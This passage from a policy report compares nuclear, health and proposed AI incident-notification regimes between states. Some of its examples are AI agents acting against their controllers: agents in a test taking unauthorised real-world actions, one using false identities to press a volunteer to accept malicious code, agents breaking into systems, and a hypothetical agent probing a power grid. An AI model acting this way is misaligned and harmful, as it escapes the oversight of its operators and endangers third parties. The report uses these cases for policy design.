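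The last question replaces the one about travel and trade, and it covers incidents that could look like attacks. Suppose the agent in D's grid had done no damage and officials doubted whether it had escaped its developer's control. They would still answer "yes" to the questions about unusual behaviour and a forceful response, so A would have to report it. A faulty update to a translation app sold in 40 countries would get only one "yes", for spread, so A would not have to report it.

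The rule works less well for a gang that uses cloned voices to rob pensioners in six countries. Because the harm is serious and has spread, A must notify everyone, even though gangs run such scams all the time. An outbreak usually starts in one place and may stay there, whereas an AI service can go on sale in a hundred countries on its first day. If the answer about spread is nearly always "yes", then one "yes" to any of the other three questions is enough to require notification, and seven of the eight possible sets of answers to them include one. A better question would be whether the harm is spreading across borders faster than the company can stop it.

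### Triggers for the US-China channel

American experts have suggested triggers for the channel between Washington and Beijing. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

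Chan's trigger would produce far fewer messages than Triolo's. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so ordinary products would misbehave less often. Any of those runs that got into a Chinese system would have called for a message to Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but not under Chan's.

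A definition from three US agencies falls between the two. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices on "control incidents", Eurasia Review reported. The agencies define these as significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or adversary. Washington could adopt this as its threshold for calling Beijing, but Beijing would also need to use a similar one for the channel to work.

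Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A bilateral link can easily carry news of an accident. It can also carry news of an attack by criminals, since A gains from making clear that its government isn't involved. But a state that is attacking D is very unlikely to notify D. Sisson also told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command and control, or something similarly critical, both countries' leaders should hear of it quickly. So a usable rule must also specify how senior the recipient should be.

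The governments' descriptions have changed. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but didn't explain how it would work. Around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that notices could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and any action by an autonomous system that the other side might misinterpret as an attack. These triggers are broader than Bessent's November wording, which mentions only serious incidents involving a country's own models. They would cover an agent from B that attacks D, and they address the danger that makes a bilateral link worth having.

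Triolo thinks no threshold will work until both governments require their own companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise the officials at each end may have nothing to send.

### When officials only suspect AI

Jon Truby, a law scholar at the National University of Singapore, wants governments to agree in advance on what counts as an "AI emergency". Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* defines it as an extraordinary event that arises from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's capacity to cope. The definition includes events in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, or in which AI is one of several plausible causes. Truby would put the system under the United Nations, with agreed triggers, a severity scale and a global coordinator.

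A definition like this suits a declaration to the whole world better than a call between two rivals. If D's engineers can remove the agent from the grid without help, the event doesn't exceed D's capacity and so doesn't count as an emergency, but D might still retaliate. The Future Society, a non-profit, has a scale that separates contained incidents, urgent emergencies and crises that cause large-scale harm. The scale has the same problem, because even a contained incident can look like an attack.

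Truby includes suspected cases because the first signs of an AI emergency would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof might come late or never. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which concerns US state governors, argues that a company's internal warning should not be enough to justify emergency powers unless independent experts have examined it. Otherwise a governor could suspend laws or take private property because of a threat that never existed.

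Both positions are reasonable, because telling another government about a suspicion is much less disruptive than acting on it at home. Without shutting anything down, A can tell D that one of its companies' agents may be responsible. Truby's playbook also includes slowing high-risk AI services and switching infrastructure to manual control, and those steps call for stronger evidence. When A sends a message based on suspicion, it should give its grounds and say when it expects to know more.

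### Two cases and their messages

In the first case, a thief copies the weights of the most capable model that a company in A has built. Nobody has suffered harm yet, and the company can't tell where the copy went. In the second, an agent from A is probing the control systems of D's power grid but has damaged nothing.

A should call D first about the grid, since D's officials may already be discussing a response. A should contact its allies first about the stolen weights, because the thief may be moving the copy between servers and the chance of finding it falls every hour. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit connection. Existing reporting rules allow far more time. Under SB 53, weight theft counts as a critical incident only once it has led to death or injury, and a company then has 15 days to report it. The EU's voluntary code allows five days.

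The bilateral link also works differently in the two cases. D may be the suspected thief, in which case a detailed message would show it how much A knows, but if D had nothing to do with the theft, it is as exposed as anyone else. A can therefore send D the same text it sends to every other state and share the technical evidence only with its allies.

Messages to every layer need some of the same information. Eurasia Review proposes five items for a report on a near miss: the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps taken to contain it and the effects. These fit the grid case well, and most of them fit a theft. The table lists the minimum each layer would need in addition.

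| Layer | Stolen model weights | Agent probing D's power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral link | A company has lost control of a model; A's government is not behind any attack that uses it; an official to ask | Which company runs the agent; that no ministry ordered it; times and network addresses of the intrusion; whether it has stopped; an official to ask |
| Allied network | File sizes and digital fingerprints; how the thief got in; where the data went; what the model can do without safeguards; a request to search hosting companies | Logs; the flaws that the agent used; servers where copies may still be running; a request to shut them down |
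| Universal duty | What kind of misuse to prepare for; signs that someone is using the model; whom to contact | Which control software is at risk; how to detect the agent; how to fix the flaw or limit access until a fix exists |

D can check the times and addresses against its own systems' records of the same connections. If they match, D has some reason to believe the rest of the message. A match doesn't prove that no ministry gave the order, so D will probably want to consult as well.

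Digital fingerprints help allies only for a while. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing one number in the file changes the code, so hosting companies can use it to find exact copies of a stolen model but not altered ones. The universal message leaves out fingerprints and locations because they would help anyone trying to obtain the model.

### Setting the threshold too low or too high

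A warning is worth sending if the probability that harm will follow (p), multiplied by the harm the warning could prevent (L), is greater than the burden of sending it (c). For stolen model weights, L may be so large that a 1% chance of harm justifies a call. The burden includes both the effort of making the call and the attention recipients will withhold from the next message if this one turns out to be trivial.

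With a low threshold, that attention runs out quickly. If 193 governments each sent all the others one notice a week, every contact point would receive about 27 a day, or about 10,000 a year. If twenty of those required urgent action, a duty officer would read roughly 500 messages for each urgent one. Recipients would acknowledge messages more slowly and ask fewer questions about them, and some would send the notices to a mailbox that nobody watches at night. Senders would start to reuse the same vague text. Separating alerts from escalations, as Gomez and colleagues do, reduces the problem, because a routine alert can wait until morning and only an escalation has to wake somebody.

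A channel with a high threshold is silent, and its empty log looks the same whether nothing happened or an incident went unreported. Comparing the log with incidents that became public through the press, company reports or victims can show which is the case. If a channel had no messages for July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, either its threshold would be too high or a member would be ignoring the threshold.

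Governments have a reason to prefer a high threshold, since they admit a failure each time they send a notice. But they can more easily notice and correct a threshold that is too low than one that is too high, because recipients of too many messages will complain within weeks, while a state that should have received a warning and didn't may never find out.

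## Writing a duty to warn neighbours and tell everyone: nuclear accidents

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a government to warn the states in danger and to inform many others through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments adopted it in 1986, after the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the explosion at Chernobyl until other countries detected the fallout.

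The Chernobyl reactor exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Reaches 40-Year Mark*. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but sent no warning abroad. Radiation began to rise at some Swedish measuring stations that same day, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The institute heard of a problem only at about 10 a.m. on 28 April, after employees walking through gate monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant set off an alarm.

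The Swedes first suspected their own plant, Forsmark, and evacuated everyone not needed to keep it running. Then a research centre 200 km away and laboratories in Finland and Denmark reported high readings. A defence institute that monitored nuclear tests analysed an air sample from Stockholm and found a mixture of substances that pointed to a reactor accident. Wind calculations showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. Swedish experts had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

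The Soviet news agency TASS admitted the accident that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion. According to Demokraatti's *40 vuotta Tshernobylistä* (2026) ("40 years since Chernobyl"), a Finnish newsreader received the report during a broadcast, and the first accounts wrongly placed the plant in Belarus. TASS gave no number of victims, according to RFE/RL. A telephone call on the morning of 26 April would have reached Stockholm before the cloud did, and Swedish farmers could have kept their cows off contaminated grass from the start.

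Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, adopted the Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. It entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 132 states and four international organisations as parties. Every state that runs a nuclear power plant has joined. The 61 UN members that have not joined are mostly small or poor countries without reactors, but they include North Korea.

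### What the Convention requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has 17 articles and fills six pages in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. It covers any reactor, wherever it is, as well as fuel plants, waste stores, transport and radioactive power sources in space. It does not list nuclear weapons, but Article 3 allows states to report other accidents if they wish, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they would report accidents involving weapons.

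Under Article 2, the state responsible for the facility must "forthwith" notify the Agency and the states that the accident may physically affect. This first notice contains only the nature, time and place of the accident. The state must then "promptly" send the same recipients any information it has that could help them limit the harm. It may notify the other states directly or through the Agency, so a government in the middle of a disaster can meet both duties by communicating only with the Agency.

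Under Article 4, the Agency must forward the first notice at once to all parties, its own member states, any other state the accident may affect, and relevant international organisations. It sends the details only to parties, members and organisations that ask for them.

The notifying state may mark details as confidential, and recipients may otherwise use them without restriction. This clause covers only the details, so a state has no right to stop the Agency from passing on the first notice. The treaty therefore has no waiting period between notifying affected neighbours and notifying everyone else. Denmark might learn more than Peru, but both would learn that something had happened.

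Under Article 5, the state must give the known or assumed cause of the accident and say how it expects the accident to develop. It must also describe the release and how it will probably behave over time, the weather, the results of radiation measurements, and the protective measures taken or planned. The state only has to give "data as then available", so it can't justify silence by saying that it is still investigating. It must send updates at intervals until the emergency ends.

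Affected states can also ask for consultations, and the notifying state must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable. A companion treaty adopted the same day lets any party ask others for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. Notifying, consulting and requesting help each have their own rules, and only notification is close to automatic.

Every party must name a contact point that is always available, and the Agency keeps the list. Article 9 invites states to make bilateral or regional arrangements on the same subject, and Article 10 leaves existing and future agreements intact. Governments can therefore add faster layers without renegotiating the universal one, but alerting a close ally doesn't release them from the duty to notify the Agency.

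The Convention's main weakness is that the responsible state decides whether a release could matter abroad and which states it may affect. The Convention also requires notice "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours. A party that suspects a breach can seek negotiations and, after a year without agreement, arbitration or a hearing at the International Court of Justice, but any party may opt out of arbitration and the Court when it joins. An early law-journal note, *Chernobyl: Its Implications for International Atomic Energy Regulation*, recommended amending the Convention to cover all nuclear incidents, not only accidents. That would have removed much of the sender's discretion but required many more messages. The Convention's text has not changed since 1986.

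### The European and bilateral layers

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, set up its own system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE), in December 1987. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987 on Community arrangements* (1987) requires a member state to notify the European Commission and the members likely to be affected when it decides on widespread measures to protect its public from radiation. The cause can be an accident at home or abnormal radiation from an unknown source.

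This trigger leaves less room for argument than the Convention's. A government can debate for days whether a radioactive cloud will matter abroad, but it can hardly dispute that it has evacuated a town. Under such a rule, the evacuation of Pripyat would have obliged Moscow to tell others on 27 April. The rule also applies to countries affected by an accident elsewhere. Sweden was not yet a member in 1986, but a member that restricted grazing because of fallout would have had to report it, and the Commission would have forwarded the report to countries that had not yet taken measurements. The trigger fails when a government should protect its own people but does nothing.

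The Commission must immediately forward what it receives to all the other members. It must also tell them about any nuclear accident it hears of outside the Community, so news from the rest of the world reaches the European layer. The details include some that the Convention leaves out, such as radiation in food and drinking water and the steps a government is taking to inform the public. Members that receive an alert must report the measures they take in response and the radiation levels they find, so a single alert produces a picture of the whole continent. The Convention doesn't require anything of a state that receives a notice.

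The decision also provides for round-the-clock contact points and regular tests of the procedures. States may withhold information if sharing it would endanger national security. Since 2001 they have also been able to send voluntary messages about smaller events. WordDisk's *ECURIE*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that they had sent more than twenty. This separate category lets a state mention a minor leak without causing alarm.

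Bilateral agreements form the innermost layer. In June 1988 a minister told the British Parliament that Britain had signed the Convention, belonged to the Community's system and had concluded bilateral agreements with Norway and Denmark in 1987 (Hansard, 1988). A similar agreement with France dated from 1983, before Chernobyl. After a serious accident at a British plant upwind of Denmark, Britain would therefore have had to notify Denmark directly, as well as the Commission and the IAEA.

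A direct call between regulators saves little time if the hub is working, since the Commission and the Agency both have to forward notices at once. An agreement between neighbours mostly adds familiarity. Austria, which has no working nuclear power plants, has information agreements with neighbours that do, including the Czech Republic and Slovenia. Officials from both sides meet regularly to discuss the plants, so when an alarm comes, the Austrians already know the reactor and the person calling. Such agreements can also cover minor faults near a border that fall below the Convention's threshold.

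The layers share some technical systems. National contact points read and post notices on the IAEA's website USIE (Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies). The Agency has developed a common data format with the Commission and others, so that an office can describe an accident once and send the same file to more than one system. Automatic monitoring stations across Europe send their readings to EURDEP, a data platform that the Commission runs, so experts can see a rise in radiation without waiting for a government to report it.

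### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In the autumn of 2017 radioactive ruthenium-106 spread across most of Europe, and no government reported a release. The warning came from scientists in the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries. Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark founded it in the mid-1980s to compare traces of radioactivity in the air. On 2 October an Italian laboratory told the others that it had found ruthenium-106 in Milan, and later that day laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported that they had detected it too (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*).

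Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian authorities published notices within about two days. On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and for any source they knew of. None of the 43 declared an accident, but 36 countries sent readings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and on 13 October the Agency sent governments a summary, which later leaked.

Masson and colleagues assembled more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout on the ground. The highest concentration was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) This concentration posed no danger to health, but it was at least 17,000 times the smallest amount that the network's laboratories can typically detect. They estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels). An explosion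 at a Siberian reprocessing plant in 1993 released about 0.5 terabecquerels of the same substance.

The paper gives several kinds of evidence for the source. The samples contained almost no other radioactive substances, which rules out a reactor accident and suggests a plant that reprocesses used fuel. Russian officials had suggested a satellite that burned up in the atmosphere, but concentrations were lower on mountains than in the valleys below, the opposite of what a satellite would cause. The samples also contained traces of ruthenium-103, half of which decays in 39 days, so the material could not have spent years in orbit. Romania's dense network of stations showed a short, wide cloud arriving from the east, and wind calculations traced it back to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses fuel. A release there would have happened between the evening of 25 September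 and noon the next day.

The evidence against Mayak itself is strong but circumstantial. The highest fallout on the ground was mostly within 20 km of the complex, though more people measure radiation there than elsewhere. A French non-governmental group found a raised level in only one of eight soil samples it took around the site. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the stable forms of ruthenium in a Vienna air filter matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor. Mayak routinely reprocesses such fuel, and few other plants reprocess any. Russia has always denied that Mayak was responsible. Europe's nuclear regulators placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*. They asked Russia about measurements on the site and did not receive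 a positive answer.

It is not certain that anyone broke the Convention. The duty applies to releases that could matter for safety in another state, and the Agency said that the measured levels were far below those that call for protective action. On that reading, nobody had to give notice. But the operators of a plant that had just lost 250 terabecquerels could not have known that the cloud would thin out to harmless levels, and the Convention also covers releases that "may" have such an effect. The European decision did not apply because no member state took widespread protective measures. Neither legal layer, then, clearly required anyone to report what was probably the largest accidental release in the history of civilian fuel reprocessing.

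The informal layer worked, but slowly. The Ring of Five raised the alarm about a week after the release and three days after the cloud reached Romania. The delay was largely because most of its laboratories change their air filters once a week. Its scientists could say roughly where the cloud came from, but no plant had to let them in.

### Notices that arrived

Japan notified the IAEA after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but the later response drew complaints. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, saw shortcomings in the response framework while touring Japan in mid-March and soon called for reform, Diplomatic Courier reported. In early April the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea, the nearest neighbour, protested that it had received no proper warning.

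Japan's quarrel with South Korea shows that a government can keep the Agency in Vienna informed without properly notifying a neighbour. Japan was sending the Agency regular reports, but a planned discharge was a new event, and officials did not treat it as needing a separate notice. The Convention requires governments to update information "at appropriate intervals", which leaves this kind of decision to their officials. In September 2011 the Agency's members endorsed an action plan under which its staff would analyse an emergency and explain how it might develop, as well as relay information from the government concerned.

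Notice came much faster in June 2026, during a war. On a Sunday, a drone hit a store for used nuclear fuel about 15 km from the Chernobyl plant. Ukraine blamed Russia. IAEA inspectors examined the building the same day and found extensive damage but no increase in radiation, and the Agency published this on social media, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *IAEA: Ikke økt radioaktivitet* ("No increase in radioactivity"). The building contained no nuclear waste. nuclear-news' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026) reported that Rafael Grossi, the Agency's current head, described the strike to its governing board.

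This case was easy in one respect, because Ukraine wanted the world to know. The speed depended on having inspectors close enough to visit the building within hours, and one of the damaged rooms was the Agency's own office. The Agency's reassurance was more credible than a statement from either side in the war, and its inspectors needed only a radiation meter to support it. No international body has staff inside AI companies who could confirm on the day of an incident that an agent had stopped.

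### The general duty to warn

A state that has signed no treaty on notification may still have a duty to warn. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, finding that it should have both announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching warships of the immediate danger.

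The Court based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The main question was whether Albania knew about the mines. Nobody had proved who laid them, and the Court refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But it reasoned that a victim often can't get direct proof from a place that another state controls, so it should be able to rely more freely on inference. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing, because Albania was watching the channel closely.

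The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up a more specific rule in 2001. Article 17 of its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities requires the state where an emergency starts to act without delay, using the fastest means it has, to notify the states likely to be affected and give them all relevant information available. The articles don't require the states to share a border. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments use them as evidence of what the law already requires.

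Whether these rules cover AI incidents depends on the case, and the agent in D's power grid is the best candidate. Once the company has told A's government, A knows of a danger that started on its territory and threatens people in D, much as Albania knew of the mines. If A stays silent and D's hospitals lose power, D would have a serious argument that A broke the law. Before the company reports, A can say that it didn't know. The Court's reasoning about inference then helps D less than it helped Britain, because a coastal state that watches its waters will notice a minelayer, but few governments watch what an AI company's agents are doing.

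The argument is weaker for data, because the Commission's articles apply only to activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". A blackout probably qualifies, although the physical damage results from a chain of computer commands, but copying records from B's hospital probably doesn't. The stolen model weights are even harder to bring under the articles, because any harm would be done by whoever has the copy, possibly from a third country.

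States also disagree about how far the principle from Corfu applies to computer networks. France and the Netherlands hold that states have a binding duty to act against harmful operations from their territory. The United Kingdom and Israel have questioned whether such a binding rule exists for cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included the idea among its voluntary norms, which allowed both sides to accept it.

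Even on the broadest reading, the general duty wouldn't help E. Albania had to warn ships that might sail into its mines, and by analogy A would have to warn states that its agent might attack. But the agent isn't attacking E, whose ministries only run the same faulty software. Nothing in the Corfu judgment or the Commission's articles clearly obliges a government to tell others about a weakness in software they use.

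The Convention covers AI only where it threatens a release of radiation, and it does not cover near misses. Nilsson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, describes how AI could help an intruder compromise the software in a nuclear plant's control systems. If staff found the intruder in time, their government would have no duty to tell anyone, and operators of similar plants abroad might miss a useful warning.

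### What a treaty on AI could copy

Several of the nuclear clauses would work for AI with little change, while others rely on the physics of radiation.

| Clause | In nuclear law | In an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A short first notice that the hub must forward | Nature, time and place of the accident | Works; the notice names the system, the company and the kind of incident |
| Details that the sender may mark as confidential | The release, the weather, measurements, forecasts | Works, and matters more, because details can expose a flaw that nobody has fixed |
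| Contact points that are always available | Every party | Works |
| Threshold for notice | A release that could matter for safety in another state | Needs a new test, since AI has no equivalent of radiation doses |
| Protective measures at home as a trigger | EU members | Works; an order to disconnect or repair systems would start the duty |
| Choice of the states to warn first | Those that the cloud may reach | Works for known victims, not for states that share a flaw |
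| Recipients report what they measure | EU members | Works if the notice describes what to look for |
| Detection by other states | Air filters and radiation monitors | Mostly absent |

The European trigger may be the most useful clause to copy, though its drafters had only radiation in mind. Suppose A's cybersecurity agency orders A's own ministries to fix the flaw that the agent used. Under an AI version of the rule, that order would oblige A to notify the hub, which would forward the notice to E. A wouldn't need to know that E runs the software, or decide separately whether the flaw was serious enough to mention, because it would already have decided that when it ordered the fix. But a government might delay protecting its own systems to avoid giving notice. The rule would also probably have to cover confidential orders, and governments will resist that.

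The Convention's clause on which states to warn first would carry over least well to AI. After a reactor accident, officials can use the wind forecast to list the countries at risk, but they can't use a forecast to find out who runs a piece of faulty software. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely more than the Convention does on notifying everyone, and less on the sender's judgment about who is in danger.

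The lack of a similar way to detect AI incidents is a larger problem. Much of the pressure to report a nuclear accident comes from the expectation that foreign laboratories will find it within days, so a government loses little by notifying first. A government that wants to hide an AI incident has much less reason to expect discovery.

National cybersecurity teams could try to build something like the Ring of Five by comparing traces of intrusions every week. This would be harder than monitoring ruthenium-106, because computer networks receive hostile traffic all the time, whereas any trace of ruthenium-106 in the air means that something has happened. An agent's login attempts also look much like anyone else's. The teams would need a sign that only the agent leaves, and the company that runs it is best placed to provide one. Governments could require agents to identify themselves in their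 traffic, but this would help only while a runaway agent kept doing so.

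## Giving a central body power to act on unofficial reports: disease outbreaks

Under the nuclear convention, the first notice has to come from the government responsible for the accident. Under the International Health Regulations, governments report outbreaks, but the World Health Organization (WHO) may also collect reports from doctors, journalists and laboratories, ask the government concerned to confirm them, and in some circumstances tell other states over its objections. A hub for AI alerts with the same power could act on unofficial reports of an incident, meaning those from anyone other than the responsible government.

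The Regulations also have more parties than the nuclear convention, 197 against 132, partly because a state has to decide to join the convention, while the Regulations bind every WHO member that doesn't object by a deadline. WHO's constitution lets its annual assembly of member states make rules in this way. No international body that works mainly on AI has such a power, so governments would probably have to be persuaded one at a time to accept a universal duty for AI.

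### How a report reaches other states

Every state must name a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. If an event requires notification under the four questions of Annex 2, this office must tell WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The government must then keep sending WHO the information it has on laboratory results, cases, deaths and control measures.

Officials also have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, so a government can take three days to report it after the news reaches the capital without missing either deadline, and a city health office may have known about it before the capital did.

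A state must also report evidence of a danger outside its own territory. If a traveller from state A falls ill in state B, B must inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. State A therefore can't keep an outbreak secret for long by staying silent once people carry the disease abroad.

WHO may also take reports from unofficial sources. Before acting on one, it must try to verify it with the government concerned, which has 24 hours to reply and provide whatever information it has. WHO then offers to help assess the risk. If the government declines and the danger is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account. WHO can keep a source's name confidential where there is good reason, which matters to a doctor who could lose their job for reporting an outbreak.

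Information that governments send to WHO themselves has more protection. WHO may use it to assess the outbreak and offer help, but unless the government agrees, WHO may not make it generally available to other states until one of these conditions holds:

- WHO has declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal worldwide alarm.
- WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
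- Control measures are unlikely to succeed, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out.
- Travel or trade that the outbreak may affect requires immediate international controls.

WHO must consult the government before sharing information on these grounds, but the government can't veto the sharing or a declaration of emergency. If, after 48 hours, the government and WHO's director-general still disagree about whether to declare an emergency, a committee of outside experts gives its view and the director-general decides.

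These rules give governments a reason to notify WHO, because doing so gives them some control over who sees the information. If a government says nothing and a journalist reports the outbreak first, the four conditions don't apply to the journalist's information, and WHO can share it after trying to verify it.

### What governments changed after COVID-19

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024, and these took effect on 19 September 2025. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to help with implementation, but barely changed the rules on reporting.

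*The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) traces how "may" became "should" in the new text. A government with too little information to know whether it must notify "should" now keep WHO advised, and WHO "should" now share its information with other states when a government refuses its help. The negotiators deliberately avoided "shall", which creates a firm duty elsewhere in the Regulations. Phelan and Gostin attribute this to governments that understood the value of early notice but "zealously defended their national sovereignty". Gostin sat on the expert committee that reviewed the proposals, so he knew what governments had turned down.

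Eleven states, including Germany, Canada, Brazil and the United States, rejected even this version. Seven of them did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first. The other four, Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have objected for political reasons. The older wording still applies to states that have rejected the amendments, so the director-general could declare a pandemic emergency that some governments don't recognise as a legal category.

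### The European Union's inner layer

The EU has its own Early Warning and Response System, which links national health authorities, the European Commission and the EU's disease-control agency. Under the current rules, set in Regulation 2022/2371, a national authority must enter an alert when a serious health threat is unusual, growing quickly or likely to overwhelm one country, and when it may also affect more than one member state and need a coordinated response. The Commission can enter an alert too, so it doesn't have to wait for the country where the outbreak started to report it.

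Article 19 requires a member state that notifies WHO of a possible international emergency to "simultaneously" enter an alert in the EU system. This rule applies until the two systems are fully interoperable, after which a single message could presumably serve both.

Suppose doctors in Lyon find a cluster of unexplained pneumonia, and at noon on Monday French officials conclude that they must notify WHO. They have until noon on Tuesday to do so, and they must alert the EU at the same time. Spain and Poland therefore can't learn of the cluster from WHO before France has told them.

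The Article allows a country to alert the EU before WHO, but not after. The French officials may enter the EU alert on Monday afternoon and notify WHO the next morning. Under WHO's own deadline, the EU's lead can last no more than a day after the officials finish their assessment. Together, the two rules work as a hold period, although neither uses the term.

The 2022 regulation sets no deadline in hours for authorities to enter an EU alert. *Alert notifications in the EWRS*, part of a 2017 decision under the law that the regulation replaced, required an alert within 24 hours of an authority becoming aware of the threat, even if details were missing. Unless the matter is too urgent, the current regulation requires governments to consult one another before they introduce health measures, which gives neighbours a chance to object before a border closes.

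### The first weeks of COVID-19

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructed the start of the pandemic from interviews, government submissions and WHO's internal documents. WHO's members had requested the review. WHO (2020) published its own day-by-day timeline, and the *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds some steps inside China. The table combines these three accounts with a few well-documented events from other sources.

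| Date | Chinese authorities | Networks and other governments | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia | | |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | Taiwan and several other health authorities ask WHO for information | Staff find the bulletin and a press report |
| 1–2 January 2020 | A Wuhan laboratory sequences almost the whole genome of the virus | WHO informs a network of health agencies and laboratories | Asks China for information, twice |
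| 3 January | Officials brief WHO on 44 cases | The heads of the Chinese and US disease-control agencies speak by telephone at about this time | Formally requests verification |
| 4–5 January | | | Mentions the cluster on Twitter, then alerts all states |
| 9–11 January | A full genome sequence becomes public | The Commission opens an alert in the EU system | Reports that the cause is a new coronavirus |
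| 13–16 January | Health officials warn of a major public health event on a closed call | Thailand and Japan report cases | Relays China's finding of "no clear evidence" of spread between people |
| 20–23 January | Experts confirm spread between people; Wuhan locks down | The United States reports a case | The emergency committee splits |
| 30 January | | 18 countries outside China have cases | Declares an international emergency |

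The unofficial route worked within a day. The Independent Panel counts three ways in which WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December: the e-mail from Taiwan, a press report that a disease-monitoring service had translated, and the Wuhan bulletin, which WHO's office in China found online. The Chinese government sent none of them to WHO. In an earlier timeline, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission "reported" the cluster, which readers could easily take for an official notification. In a later version, WHO made clear that its own office had picked up the news, as Dawn reported.

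WHO took five more days to alert all states, three waiting for China's briefing and two before it sent the notice. Whether China missed its 24-hour deadline depends on which request the deadline ran from. WHO's regional office asked for information on 1 January, but the Independent Panel dates the formal request for verification to 3 January, the same day as the briefing. WHO told its network of partner agencies on 2 January, three days before most governments heard, and the call between the two agency heads gave the US government a source that most others lacked.

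Governments took longer to learn the most important fact, whether people could infect one another. Chinese scientists had nearly the whole genome on 2 January, but no full sequence was public until 11 January. On 14 January, Chinese health officials privately warned of a major public health event. That same day, WHO repeated on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of spread between people, although at a press briefing it called limited spread "certainly possible". On 20 January, fifteen days after the first alert to all states, Chinese experts confirmed on television that people were infecting one another.

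When WHO asks a government to verify a report, the answer may be wrong or incomplete. Unofficial sources can correct it only if people are free to speak. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus. The Independent Panel thinks WHO could have partly made up for the missing evidence by telling countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until evidence shows otherwise.

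The declaration took another eight days. The Panel believes the outbreak probably already met the criteria when the emergency committee first met on 22 January. The next day, the committee's members were evenly divided. Several wanted more information and disliked having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. While negotiating the 2024 amendments, states considered a lower "early action alert" but rejected it, so the committee would face the same choice today.

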